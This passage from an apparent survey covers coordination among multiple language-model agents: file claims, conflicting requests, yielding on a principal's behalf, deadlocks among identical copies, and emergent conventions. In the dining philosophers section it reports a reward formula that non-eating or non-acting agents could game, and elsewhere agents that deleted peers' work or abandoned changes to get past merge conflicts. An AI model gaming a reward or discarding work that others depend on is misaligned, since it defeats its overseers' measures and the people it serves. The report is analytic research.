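The fall to 0% was almost guaranteed, because the simulated agents always obeyed the record and the record was accurate. The weak result for leases alone is more useful. A lease stops two agents from doing a task at the same time, but an agent can still repeat the task after the first has finished and released it. In a separate run with heavier competition, agents with only leases repeated completed tasks 180 times, compared with 36 times for agents with no coordination. The lease-only agents also had 128 episodes of starvation, in which the system refused an agent's lease requests several times in a row.

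Carlini's agents had a record of this kind in their test results, since a fixed bug no longer caused a test to fail. A project without good tests would need to keep an explicit list.

### Claims on files

*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) studied claims with real language models. The agents worked in one shared folder, where they could see each other's edits almost at once, and had tools for claiming files and posting messages. The claim tool returned an error if a teammate already held the file, but claims were only advisory because an agent could still edit the file.

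Cho and Lee kept file claims advisory so that agents could fix each other's mistakes. In one case, an agent corrected an error in a file its teammate had claimed. A strict lock would have prevented the correction. The researchers checked six runs for agents fixing each other's bugs and found it in two.

Even a small team needs some way to avoid collisions. If two agents each choose one of five files at random, they have a 20% chance of choosing the same one. With four agents, the chance that at least two choose the same file is 81%.

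In the main comparison, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had ten minutes to write a financial ledger of at least 15 files. Another instance of the model graded the results from 0 to 1. Pairs using AgentRoom averaged 0.669. Pairs that used the same amount of computing but worked separately, with a program combining their files at the end, averaged 0.456. A single agent with the same time limit averaged 0.544, so adding a second agent without coordination lowered the average score.

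This comparison is somewhat unfair to separate work. When both agents wrote a file with the same name, the program kept the later version and discarded the other, whereas Git would have reported a conflict. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the claims. Pairs with only the shared folder scored 0.575, and instructions to collaborate raised that to 0.588. Adding the tools for claims and messages raised the average to 0.669, but one of the groups had only seven runs, so this last increase could be due to chance.

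A smaller test suggests that agents coordinate more reliably when they make claims through the claim tool than through ordinary messages. All seven runs with the tool succeeded. One of the two runs with ordinary messages failed because both agents posted at the same moment and neither noticed the clash.

A partner also made agents less likely to give up. Across four tasks and three models, agents working alone abandoned 31% of runs, typically after writing one short file, while pairs in AgentRoom abandoned 5%. But larger teams didn't do better. On the ledger task, three agents averaged 0.553 and four averaged 0.489, and message traffic grew faster than team size.

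### Agents working for different programmers

The agents in each of these teams shared a goal. Agents working for different programmers may not know about each other, and each can complete its own request while damaging the other's work.

To test this, Mediratta and colleagues built 155 pairs of requests for real open-source projects. In 85 pairs, both requests required changes to the same code, as in the Ansible example. In the other 70, the changes had to fit together, such as when one agent's code produced data that the other's had to read. A pair succeeded only if the final code satisfied both requests. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8, which attempted 50 pairs of the first type and 35 of the second.

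| Arrangement | Changes to the same code | Changes that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% |
| At once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| At once, told that a peer exists | 26% | 60% |
| At once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| At once, with messages at set points | 22% | 71% |
| At once, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% |

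Six combinations of other models and coding programs showed the same pattern. For changes to the same code, their average success rate was 60% when one agent handled both requests or two agents took turns, and 19% when two agents worked at the same time without knowing about each other.

Taking turns used about as many tokens as working at once, so its main drawback is delay. Mediratta and colleagues object that it becomes impractical with a hundred agents, each waiting for 99 others. But agents only need to take turns when their changes affect each other. Huang's ATM is designed to detect this before any agent writes to a shared file. It lets edits to separate parts of the file proceed, combines those that are compatible, queues others, and blocks any that it can't safely classify. The evidence for it so far comes mainly from small designed tests and a few real cases.

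The second agent in a sequence can also undo the first one's work. When both changed the same code, the second agent removed at least half of the lines the first had added in 23% of hand-offs. Across all tests in which agents took turns, showing them the history of earlier edits raised the rate of such removals from 15% to 30%. The agents often seemed to treat a peer's edits as a failed attempt at their own task. Knowing that another agent had made a change evidently wasn't enough to stop them from removing it. A note stating which request the change served might work better, but the researchers didn't test one.

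Messages often came too late to help. Agents usually sent their plans before they started editing, but they checked for replies mainly at the beginning and end of their work. Recipients left about a third of the messages unread, and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Of the runs in which agents agreed on a concrete plan for changing the same code, 61% still ended in a merge conflict, often because both agents edited the same function. In other cases, the agents deadlocked because each left the merging to the other.

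Deciding who would edit the contested code seems to have helped more. When agents knew each other's requests, they gave one agent that job in 85% of their conversations about changes to the same code. Runs in which they did so succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest, although pairs of requests that were easy to divide may also have been easier overall.

The researchers deliberately chose requests that interact, so these rates don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary projects. The agents that worked at the same time also had no chance to repair the combined code, which a programmer would do after Git reported a conflict.

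### Yielding on a principal's behalf

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a set of messages that agents with different principals can use to announce plans and settle conflicts. In one demonstration, two Claude agents work for two programmers, Alice and Bob. Alice's agent plans to edit two files to fix a security bug in how a website expires login tokens. Bob's agent plans to remove duplicated login code from those two files and a third. Each agent announces its plan before editing, and a coordinating program detects the overlap.

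The program gives neither agent priority. It asks each separately how to resolve the conflict. Alice's agent replies that the security fix should go first and that Bob's agent can adapt its changes afterwards. Bob's agent agrees that its work can wait. Bob's agent later submits a change based on the old files, and the program rejects it as stale. The agent then reads Alice's version, redoes the work and submits it again.

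This was an easy case because one agent was making an urgent repair and the other was only tidying. Both agents also ran on the same company's models. Qian and colleagues accept that negotiations may vary from run to run. In another of their demonstrations, both agents disputed the conflict and a third agent had to arbitrate.

Bob's agent delayed his changes by yielding, and he paid for the extra work. The agent didn't ask him first, which seems reasonable in this case. Suppose the security fix takes ten minutes and the tidying takes two hours. Letting the fix go first makes Bob wait ten minutes longer, while letting the tidying go first would leave the security bug open for two more hours. Bob gave his agent a task without specifying its place in the queue, and few programmers would want a message about a ten-minute delay. An agent can yield on its own judgement when it gives up only its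 turn, the delay is short and its principal will still get everything they asked for.

Bob's agent should record the concession when the delay is long enough for Bob to notice, or when its reason for yielding came from the peer. It took the urgency of Alice's fix on trust, and agents can exaggerate urgency. The entry should state who asked, what reason they gave and how the delay affected Bob's work. If Bob then finds that his agent has yielded to the same colleague twelve times in a month, he can object. Without a record he may never find out, because a project's normal history doesn't show claims that the system refused or work that an agent abandoned, as Sarkar points out.

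An agent should ask before yielding if that would mean dropping or changing part of the request, missing a deadline or throwing away finished work. In the Ansible example, the second agent could resolve the conflict by leaving out dotted names, but it would then have given up what its programmer wanted. Cursor's workers did much the same when they abandoned their changes to get past a conflict.

In 15% of the conversations in which agents knew each other's requests, one agent implemented both requests and the other withdrew. The withdrawing agent's programmer loses nothing if the combined code does what they asked. That agent should therefore test the code against its own request before reporting that the work is done, and should say which agent did the work.

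A principal can make concessions only on their own behalf. If Bob's agent wants to overwrite Alice's finished work, it needs her agreement or a decision from an arbiter whom both principals accept. Bob's permission isn't enough. MPAC similarly rejects decisions from anyone without authority over the conflict.

Asking can also slow the work, since people may take hours to answer. If nobody settles a conflict in time, MPAC blocks new changes to the contested files. This protects existing work but leaves both agents stuck until someone decides. An agent that needs to ask should do so as soon as it sees the overlap, ideally before it has written any code. It should also release any claim on the file while it waits, so that the other agent doesn't have to wait too.

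## Copies of one language model competing for the same resource

The sixteen coding agents that all fixed the same bug and overwrote each other's work were copies of one model. Developers often build teams this way. Copies that see the same situation tend to do the same thing. Acting alike helps when they need to agree, but it causes trouble when only one of them can have a resource or when each should take a different one.

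### Why copies can't reliably split up

In 1980, the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed that identical processors in a symmetrical network can't choose a leader if their program doesn't use randomness. If two processors start in the same state and receive the same messages, they take the same step and end up in the same state again. This repeats at every step, so they never become different.

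A language model normally adds some randomness. It gives each possible answer a probability and draws one, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. Two copies with the same input can therefore make different choices by luck. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, worked out how far luck can take them. Suppose *N* agents each draw one of *K* targets, independently and with the same probabilities. The chance that they all pick different targets is at most

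(1 − 1/*K*) × (1 − 2/*K*) × … × (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*).

Copies that choose independently have the best chance of all picking different targets when each copy is equally likely to pick any of the *K* targets. The first agent can pick anything, the second avoids the first one's target with probability 1 − 1/*K*, the third avoids both earlier targets with probability 1 − 2/*K*, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives the highest possible chance of avoiding a clash, which is 50% for two agents and two targets, and 0.24% for eight agents and eight targets.

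Spare targets make it easier for agents to avoid choosing the same one. Two agents choosing among eight targets can pick different ones up to 87.5% of the time. But to clear all eight in four steps, they must pick different targets at every step while fewer remain, so their chance of success is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%.

No shared prompt, temperature or choice of model can beat these limits while the copies draw from the same probabilities. Real models often fall well short of them because they choose some options much more often than others. If a model picks the first task on a list 90% of the time, two copies will clash at least 81% of the time. There is no such limit when the copies are trying to make the same choice, since a model that always picks the first task always matches its copies.

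Yuan and colleagues built a test, DivvyBench, to compare competition with cooperation. Two copies of a model have ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table, and can't send messages. In the competitive version, a copy gets a ball only if the other doesn't reach for it in the same step. In the cooperative version, both have to reach for the same ball. With an ordinary prompt, copies of Qwen3.5-35B completed 97% of cooperative episodes but 41% of competitive ones.

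Asking each copy to predict the other's move raised the success rate to 73% in the competitive version but lowered it to 87% in the cooperative one. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time in the cooperative version and about 30% in the competitive one. If each copy expects the other to take the red ball and so reaches for the blue one, they clash over the blue ball. To avoid this, each would also have to predict the other's prediction, and if both then revise in the same way, they clash again.

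### Five diners and five forks

Copies can also block each other when each takes a different thing that another copy needs. In the dining philosophers problem, a standard puzzle in computing, five diners sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A diner needs the forks on both sides to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left and keep it, nobody can eat.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave every seat to a copy of the same model. When the diners acted simultaneously and couldn't communicate, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Diners that moved at random deadlocked in only 13%, probably because one of them usually happened to wait or reach the other way. Each model played 20 or 30 episodes, too few to show that GPT-5.2 did clearly worse than random play.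 The models date from 2025, and the deadlock counts include episodes that ran out of time.

With ten diners, the deadlock rate fell to 10% for Gemini and 17% for Llama. Deadlock requires every diner to hold one fork, so a single diner who breaks the pattern can prevent it, and a larger group is more likely to include one. This relies on some variation between the copies, because ten diners who always reached left first would deadlock just as five would.

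In a sequel, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, scored each episode with a formula:

reward = *D* + 0.5*M* − 0.3*V* − 0.1*I*.

*D* is 1 if the diners avoid deadlock and 0 otherwise. *M* is the average number of meals per diner per round, and *V* is the variance in the number of meals among diners. *I* is the share of actions that are "think", an option that does nothing.

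Copies of Mistral-Small 24B earned an average reward of 0.827 although no diner ate. They avoided deadlock in 83.3% of episodes, which gave them 0.833, and lost 0.006 for idleness. They lost nothing for inequality because all the diners had zero meals. GPT-5.4's diners ate about 1.4 meals per episode between them, but they deadlocked more often and earned only 0.454. The software couldn't read any of another model's output as actions, so that model did nothing and earned a perfect 1.0.

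An agent trained on this reward could learn that never picking up a fork is rewarded nearly as well as eating. Hasan and BusiReddyGari trained two models on it, and meals for the larger one, Qwen3-14B, fell from 2% of the maximum to 0.8%. That drop comes from a single training run and may be chance, but the reward formula still shows that a benchmark needs to count meals as well as deadlocks.

### Nine agents and a recovered server

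Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, studied a choice closer to the work of deployed agents. Sixteen agents each have one job to finish before a deadline. In each round, an agent sends its job to server A or server B, or waits. A can take six jobs per round and B can take two. If a server gets too many requests, it accepts some at random, and the agents it turns down have to try again.

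The copies moved together even when both servers worked normally. In one test, the prompt showed 16 agents running GPT-6 Luna how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 first chose server A, the ten that A refused switched to server B, and the eight that B refused went back to A. This happened in all 12 runs. When the prompt left out the counts, most of the refused agents tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

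In the main experiments, server A fails and later recovers, but the status report is two rounds old and still lists it as down. The agents can't benefit from the recovery until one of them tries A. With only the basic instructions, no agent tried it in hundreds of decisions by each of two models. When the researchers added 69 words explaining that A might recover, and used a more detailed status report, 99% of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents tried it at once. Twelve agents then competed for its six slots, and most groups left server B idle.

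The researchers then set up a final round in which nine jobs remained and every agent saw a record of A serving a request. All nine Haiku agents chose A in every run. Six jobs finished, but eight would have if two or three agents had chosen B. Any agent would also have improved its own chance of success by switching to B alone, from six in nine to certain. Each agent had understood the evidence correctly, but nothing in its prompt singled it out to go to B.

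If every agent independently chose A with a probability of 74%, the group would finish 7.40 jobs on average, the most any shared probability can achieve. None of the five models reached that figure. Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 behaved much like Haiku and finished about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite erred the other way. It sent two thirds of its requests to the smaller server and finished 4.88 jobs. Telling Haiku agents that nine were still active changed nothing.

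Unanimity isn't always wasteful. Haiku agents still all chose A when there were six jobs left instead of nine, or when there was one more round before the deadline. They lost nothing in either case, because A could handle all the jobs in time.

### Why different numbers helped

Ezaki and colleagues next put a number between 0 and 1 in each agent's prompt without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs finished, out of eight.

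| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The last two columns used the same 24 numbers and the same set of prompts, grouped differently. Sol chose A about equally often in both, 160 of 216 times with shared numbers and 158 with different ones.

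Sol seems to have used a threshold to turn the number into a choice. In a separate test, it never chose B when its number was below 0.7, but did so two thirds of the time when the number was higher. If nine agents have different numbers, two or three of them usually choose B, which is what the group needs. If they all have the same number, they are all on the same side of the threshold. In 17 of the 24 groups with a shared number, every agent chose A. The other seven groups sent most of their requests to B and finished only two to four jobs.

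The number helped because it differed between agents and the model acted on it. Haiku ignored it, Luna nearly did, and in another test Opus refused 72 of the 216 requests that contained such a number. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will use an unexplained number.

### A warning that emptied a road

A prompt that reminds agents about the crowd can worsen crowding if every copy gets the same reminder. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads each day. A road took 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everyone used it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip.

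When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the same message and switch to that road. About 96% of the agents now stayed on the crowded road, in effect yielding the other road to one another, and trips averaged 95 minutes. With 47 drivers on the crowded road and 3 on the other, a driver could have cut the trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but the agents kept expecting many others to switch, which never happened. The pattern lasted for all 100 rounds of the longest runs.

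Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none, because the different messages made up for the lack of variety among the copies. In groups of 20, the agents without the warning saw the previous day's travel times instead. Trips averaged 71 minutes when nobody got the warning, 65 when five did and 95 when all did. Agents that saw travel times chose the less crowded road about 70% of the time, and warned agents about 4% of the time. If 30% got the warning, about 50% of all agents would choose that road (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%).

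People already had that variety. In twelve groups of 20 people, some usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it throughout, and trips averaged 62 minutes with either message. When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' 80, so anyone who had delegated the choice to an agent would have had a longer trip.

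The effect depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes to trips for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering cut trips under the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. But more reasoning doesn't reliably prevent crowding, because copies of GPT-6 Luna at its usual reasoning setting crowded onto one road even without the warning. Every prompt also asked agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the overthinking.

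### Overload and starvation

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents decided each round whether to request one unit of a limited resource. If requests exceeded the limit, agents that had asked lost a point and agents that had not asked gained one. With four agents and two units, deciding by coin toss would overload the resource in 31.25% of rounds. Groups of smaller language models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger ones in 72.5%.

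The paper's subtitle compares this to *Lord of the Flies*, the novel about stranded boys who split into tribes. The "tribes" here are types that a statistical method found among 154 agents, which never communicated. Nearly half the agents asked for the resource in about 85% of rounds and seldom got anything, because they kept overloading it. A quarter rarely asked, and because they yielded too often, their longest spells without the resource averaged 73.5 rounds.

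Much of this comes from the prompts, most of which gave the agent a personality. Three "optimistic" agents sharing one unit overloaded it in 89% of rounds, while three "cautious" ones did so in 25%, about the same as random choice. The runs used models from three companies, and the groups of large and small models may have differed in their assigned personalities or in how much randomness the researchers added, so the results are weak evidence that larger models coordinate worse.

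Two of the paper's figures also seem to conflict. The paper classifies 19 of 20 large-model agents from four-agent runs as a type that contributed to an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. But exceeding the capacity of two units takes at least three of the four agents, so with an overload rate of 72.5%, the average agent would contribute to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. The figures may come from different runs, but if not, one of them must be wrong.

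### Two models that did well

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu et al., 2026) reports results that seem to contradict the limits on identical agents. The researchers had two copies of a model play a series of one-round games without communicating, and told each in its prompt that the other was running the same model. They scored the pair's combined payoff on a scale where 1 is the best possible result and 0 is the result of a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four.

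One of GPT-5.6 Luna's four good results is in the anti-coordination game, in which both players gain by choosing different actions. In the simplest form of that game, copies that draw from the same probabilities can't average more than 0. With two actions, for example, they choose differently at most half the time, which corresponds to a score of 0. Luna's score of at least 0.86 therefore suggests that the two copies had different inputs.

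The copies probably had a way to break the tie. The researchers queried them "as Players 1 and 2", although their discussion says that the agents had no player index to use for this. If each prompt gave the player's number, or showed which side of the payoff table was that player's, both copies could follow a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first action and Player 2 takes the second" without communicating.

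On this reading, the study shows that some models can exploit a small difference between copies, but not that copies can choose different actions without one. A label wasn't enough for weaker models. Several open-weight models scored below −0.5 in the anti-coordination game, so they matched each other more often than they would have by playing at random. Sinishaw and colleagues tested only open-weight models in teams of two or three, because the hosted ones cost too much to run. When the teams had three actions to choose from, most models scored below 0 in most games.

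### Labels and a rule for using them

DivvyBench also shows that giving copies different role labels may have no effect by itself. With an ordinary prompt at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness, the copies completed no competitive episodes, even when the prompt called one "Leader" and the other "Follower". Both reached for the same ball, and after each clash both moved on to the same next one.

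Theory of Scene, the method Yuan and colleagues' paper is named after, is a set of instructions for using the label. Each copy works out whether the task already divides the work between the roles, then decides whether each target needs one agent, several at once or a series of steps. Finally, it divides the work for the whole team and does its own part. For example, both copies might sort the remaining balls by name, with the Leader taking the first and the Follower the second.

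Across the competitive, cooperative and mixed versions of DivvyBench, these instructions raised success to 99.6%, compared with 71.1% for copies that tried to predict each other from the same information. The largest gain was in the mixed version, where the copies had to split up for some targets and meet at others, and success rose from 54% to 99%.

The researchers then kept the instructions but removed the labels. Competitive success fell to 0.7% at temperature 0 and never exceeded 13% at higher temperatures. Calling the copies "A0" and "A1" brought success back to 93%, and calling them "Leader" and "Follower" brought it to 100%. So the copies needed both a difference between them and a shared way of using that difference.

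The copies also have to reach the same division. When the two copies saw the balls listed in different orders, success in the mixed version dropped from 99% to about 81%. Copies can also all make the same mistake. In GovSim, a game in which five agents harvest a stock that regrows, such as fish, the Theory of Scene instructions usually led agents to share out only the half they could safely take. But in some long runs, the agents divided the whole stock in a single round and destroyed it.

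A capable model may come up with its own rule. In *LoopBench*, Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) put copies of a model in a ring and asked each to pick whichever of two colours its neighbours weren't using. If all start with the same colour, they all switch, clash and switch back. Copies of OpenAI's o3 broke this cycle by waiting a turn before switching. In a small trial with a ring of three, a copy of GPT-5.1 noticed that the agents were numbered and proposed that only the lowest-numbered one switch.

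The weaker o3-mini failed on its own but succeeded in two of three trials when Parsaee and colleagues gave it o3's notes. Writing the rule into the prompt is safer than relying on every copy to discover it.

### Random numbers with instructions

Ezaki and colleagues also gave each agent a private random number and a rule for using it. Agents with numbers below 0.22, about two in nine, had to use server B, and the rest could choose freely. Haiku agents finished 7.33 jobs, up from 6.00. Luna agents fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because the ones that could choose also sent more than half of their requests to B. When the rule sent everyone else to A, Haiku and Sol followed it exactly and finished 7.46 jobs. Luna did no better than under the first rule.

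Even if every agent follows the rule, they won't fill all eight slots every time, because the number of agents that draw below 0.22 varies. Fixed labels would be more exact. If nine agents were numbered 1 to 9, with 1 to 7 using A and 8 and 9 using B, all eight slots would fill. But if agents 8 and 9 had already finished their jobs, B would sit unused. Random numbers don't require a list of which agents are still active, so they suit groups whose members come and go.

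As with retry delays, the surrounding program should ensure that the numbers differ, because copies that make up their own may favour the same ones.

### Messages and turns

Hasan and BusiReddyGari compared several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most in their first study. In the tests below, all five diners acted at the same time.

| Change | Episodes with deadlock | Meals per step |
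|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Instruction to predict the others | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to wait at random | 0% | 0.28 |
| Rule for which fork to take first | 0% | 0.73 |

With one round of messages, the diners announce their plans simultaneously, so the plans can clash just as the moves did, and no diner can revise its plan before acting. Further rounds let them see any clash and change their plans. The diners did what they had announced about three quarters of the time. Three rounds took four to five times as many calls to the model, which may be worthwhile when agents can't agree on a rule beforehand.

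Under the fork rule, even-numbered diners reach for their right fork first and odd-numbered diners for their left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork, and the one who misses it holds nothing, which leaves its other fork free for someone else. The rule produced the most meals and needed no extra calls. Random waiting also prevented deadlock but was much slower. Predicting the others worked better here than on DivvyBench, perhaps because one hesitant diner is enough to prevent deadlock. Most of these tests had only 20 episodes, so small differences in deadlock could easily be due to chance.

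Diners can also act one at a time, each seeing what the previous ones did. This ended deadlock for Gemini, Llama and GPT-5.2, but Claude Opus 4.5 still deadlocked in 60% of episodes and Grok 4.1 in 25%. Claude's diners spent 36% of their actions waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini's, and often ran out of time. In the sequel, newer models took turns in a shuffled order and still deadlocked, at rates ranging from 10% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 to 53% for GPT-5.4.

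Taking turns stops two diners from grabbing the same fork at once, but a diner needs two forks, and a neighbour may take the second one before the diner's next turn. Turns suit the server problem better because an agent needs only one action to claim a slot. If each agent could see how many slots were left, the first eight would fill them and the ninth would know to wait. However, somebody still has to set the order, and turns cause delay. If a model takes ten seconds to decide, the ninth agent can't start its turn until 80 seconds after the first agent starts.

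## Language-model agents forming a convention or meeting without one

Agents that meet often can learn what to expect from each other, so they may not need anyone else to decide who goes first. Agents from different developers may meet only once, and then each has to guess what the other will do. Researchers have tested language models in both situations.

### Agreeing on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses the naming game, a standard test of whether a group can reach agreement without a leader. A program repeatedly picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent has a record of its last five interactions. Its prompt describes a game with one partner and doesn't mention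 a group.

Two agents rarely match at first, but groups of all four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1) eventually settled on a single letter. All except Llama 2 did so within 15 "population rounds", a unit of time that grows with the size of the group. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, at about the same speed by that measure.

Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. In one test the only letters were Q and M, and Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose each about half the time. After a match, an agent nearly always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched. The bias appeared in the third interaction, because the order of earlier failures affected the agents' choices. An agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q chose M 85% of the time,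 while one that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time. Overall, 56% of third choices were M, and its lead grew as agents met others who already favoured it. Testing agents one at a time would therefore not have shown which convention a group would adopt.

The researchers then tested how firmly a group held to its letter by adding agents that always used the other one. The share of these agents needed to switch the whole group ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups dropped the less favoured letter without any such agents.

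### Negotiation or recall

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that the agents had developed anything. They noted that the simulation kept only the last matched word after a success, which makes another match on that word more likely. They also suspected that the models' training data described such games and that the models were repeating the known result. To test this, they showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the setup resembled. Most models recognised a coordination game and identified repeating the matched word as the best move after a success. Fewer correctly predicted the outcome for the whole group.

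In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues argued that the models had recognised the wrong game, since every model they asked thought it was playing against one partner. If agents had kept the first letter that worked, as the models recommended when asked, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. Recall of training data also doesn't explain why a stubborn minority could overturn an established letter.

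The reply is persuasive about the group's behaviour, but Barrie and Törnberg's test did not show whether recognising a game changes how a model plays it. Bin Tareaf (2026) compared recognition with play across several games in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* and found that recognition did not predict behaviour.

Bin Tareaf also ran the naming game on 12 smaller open-weight models. Conventions formed in ten of them, and in six the group agreed within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect agreement. A classic simulation with simple rule-following agents takes about 2,076 interactions. In the five models with surviving early records, the agents matched from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list. All of them had seen the same list in the same order, so they could match without negotiating.

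When each agent got the names in its own order, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to agree. They still kept settling on the same name, which suggests that the copies were biased toward the name itself as well as toward the top of the list. So copies do negotiate somewhat, but their shared biases give them a large head start toward agreement.

Whether agents form a convention also depends on details that should not matter, such as the prompt's format. Agents running Phi-3 formed a convention in 90% of runs when the prompt described their character in a sentence, and in none when it gave the same description as a table. In human experiments, a stubborn minority of 21% to 25% of the group can overturn a convention. Bin Tareaf could estimate this threshold for seven models, and it was 20% for two of them and at least 30% for the other five.

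### Memory, neighbours and mixed groups

A group can also reach agreement and then lose it. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, tested groups of ten copies of a model. None of the 45 groups without a record of past meetings ended in agreement. Every group with a record agreed at some point, but groups of Qwen2.5-14B still agreed at the end in only 6 of 18 runs.

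Saab and Abdallah also mixed four models in one group. When the program paired only agents with similar preferences, 21 of 189 groups ended in agreement, compared with 78 when it paired agents at random for the same number of meetings. Some other mixed groups stayed divided even though agents running different models met often, and each of those models agreed easily in groups made up only of its own copies.

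In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026), each of 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash could meet only three neighbours. Networks with tight local clusters kept more letters in use than well-mixed ones. With a longer memory, the clustered networks settled sooner, but into separate local customs. Agents that linked one cluster to another matched their partners less often. A driver who regularly travelled between a town where traffic from the right goes first and one where traffic from the left does would have a similar problem.

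### Why a turn is harder than a name

The naming game is easier than precedence because both agents succeed by choosing the same letter, and they earn the same reward whichever letter they choose. At a crossing, one agent must wait while the other goes, and each would rather go first.

A group could still use something like the naming game to choose between rules, such as "right goes first" and "left goes first". Each agent would then have to work out its role from the rule, which requires a difference both agents can see. Learning by trial is also riskier. If agents choose at random between those two rules, the two agents follow different rules in half of first meetings, and in half of those both go. A quarter of first meetings would end in a collision, so on a road agents need a shared rule before they meet.

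### Taking turns

Turn-taking is a convention in which whoever waited last time goes first this time. In the crossing game, each agent's payoff alternates between 2 and 1, so both average 1.5. The agents must meet more than once and remember who waited last time, and they need some other way to settle their first meeting. They must also agree on what counts as a turn. If both go by mistake, one may think the turn has been used while the other thinks it hasn't, and they may clash again.

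Game theorists study this with the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players prefer different options but would both rather match than not. Suppose a player gets 2 points when both choose its favourite, 1 when both choose the other's favourite, and nothing when their choices differ. If the partner alternates, a player that always chooses its favourite gets 2 points half the time and nothing otherwise, averaging 1. A player that alternates in step with the partner averages 1.5.

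People who play this game repeatedly tend to alternate. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 instead kept choosing its preferred option, even when its partner was a program that alternated. When the researchers varied the game, GPT-4 still chose whichever option it now preferred.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 coordinated better with social chain-of-thought (SCoT) prompting, which asks the model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. This suits a partner that alternates, because its next move is easy to predict, but it is less reliable when the partner is predicting too, as with the copies that picked coloured balls.

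Later models differed widely in *FAIRGAME* (2025), where pairs played the game for several rounds. By the end, Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always matched its partner, GPT-4o did so moderately often, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. A pair can match every time without taking turns if one player always gives in, so a benchmark for yielding should count who got their way as well as how often the players agreed.

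Talking does not necessarily help either. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), models that could exchange messages coordinated less in this game than models that could not, possibly because messages gave each player another chance to argue for its favourite option. Messages did help in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

When there are several things to divide, players can share them out at once instead of alternating. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with a bargaining table, where two players claim items without talking and lose points over items that both claim. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B made fewer conflicting claims than the 20-billion-parameter version and earned more for both sides. Giving the models more time to reason did not improve the results.

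### Meeting a stranger

Turn-taking doesn't help agents that meet only once. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to cooperate with a partner they have never met and can't talk to beforehand. The main test is cross-play between agents that were built separately. Both agents in a pair play each role, and the pair's score is the average.

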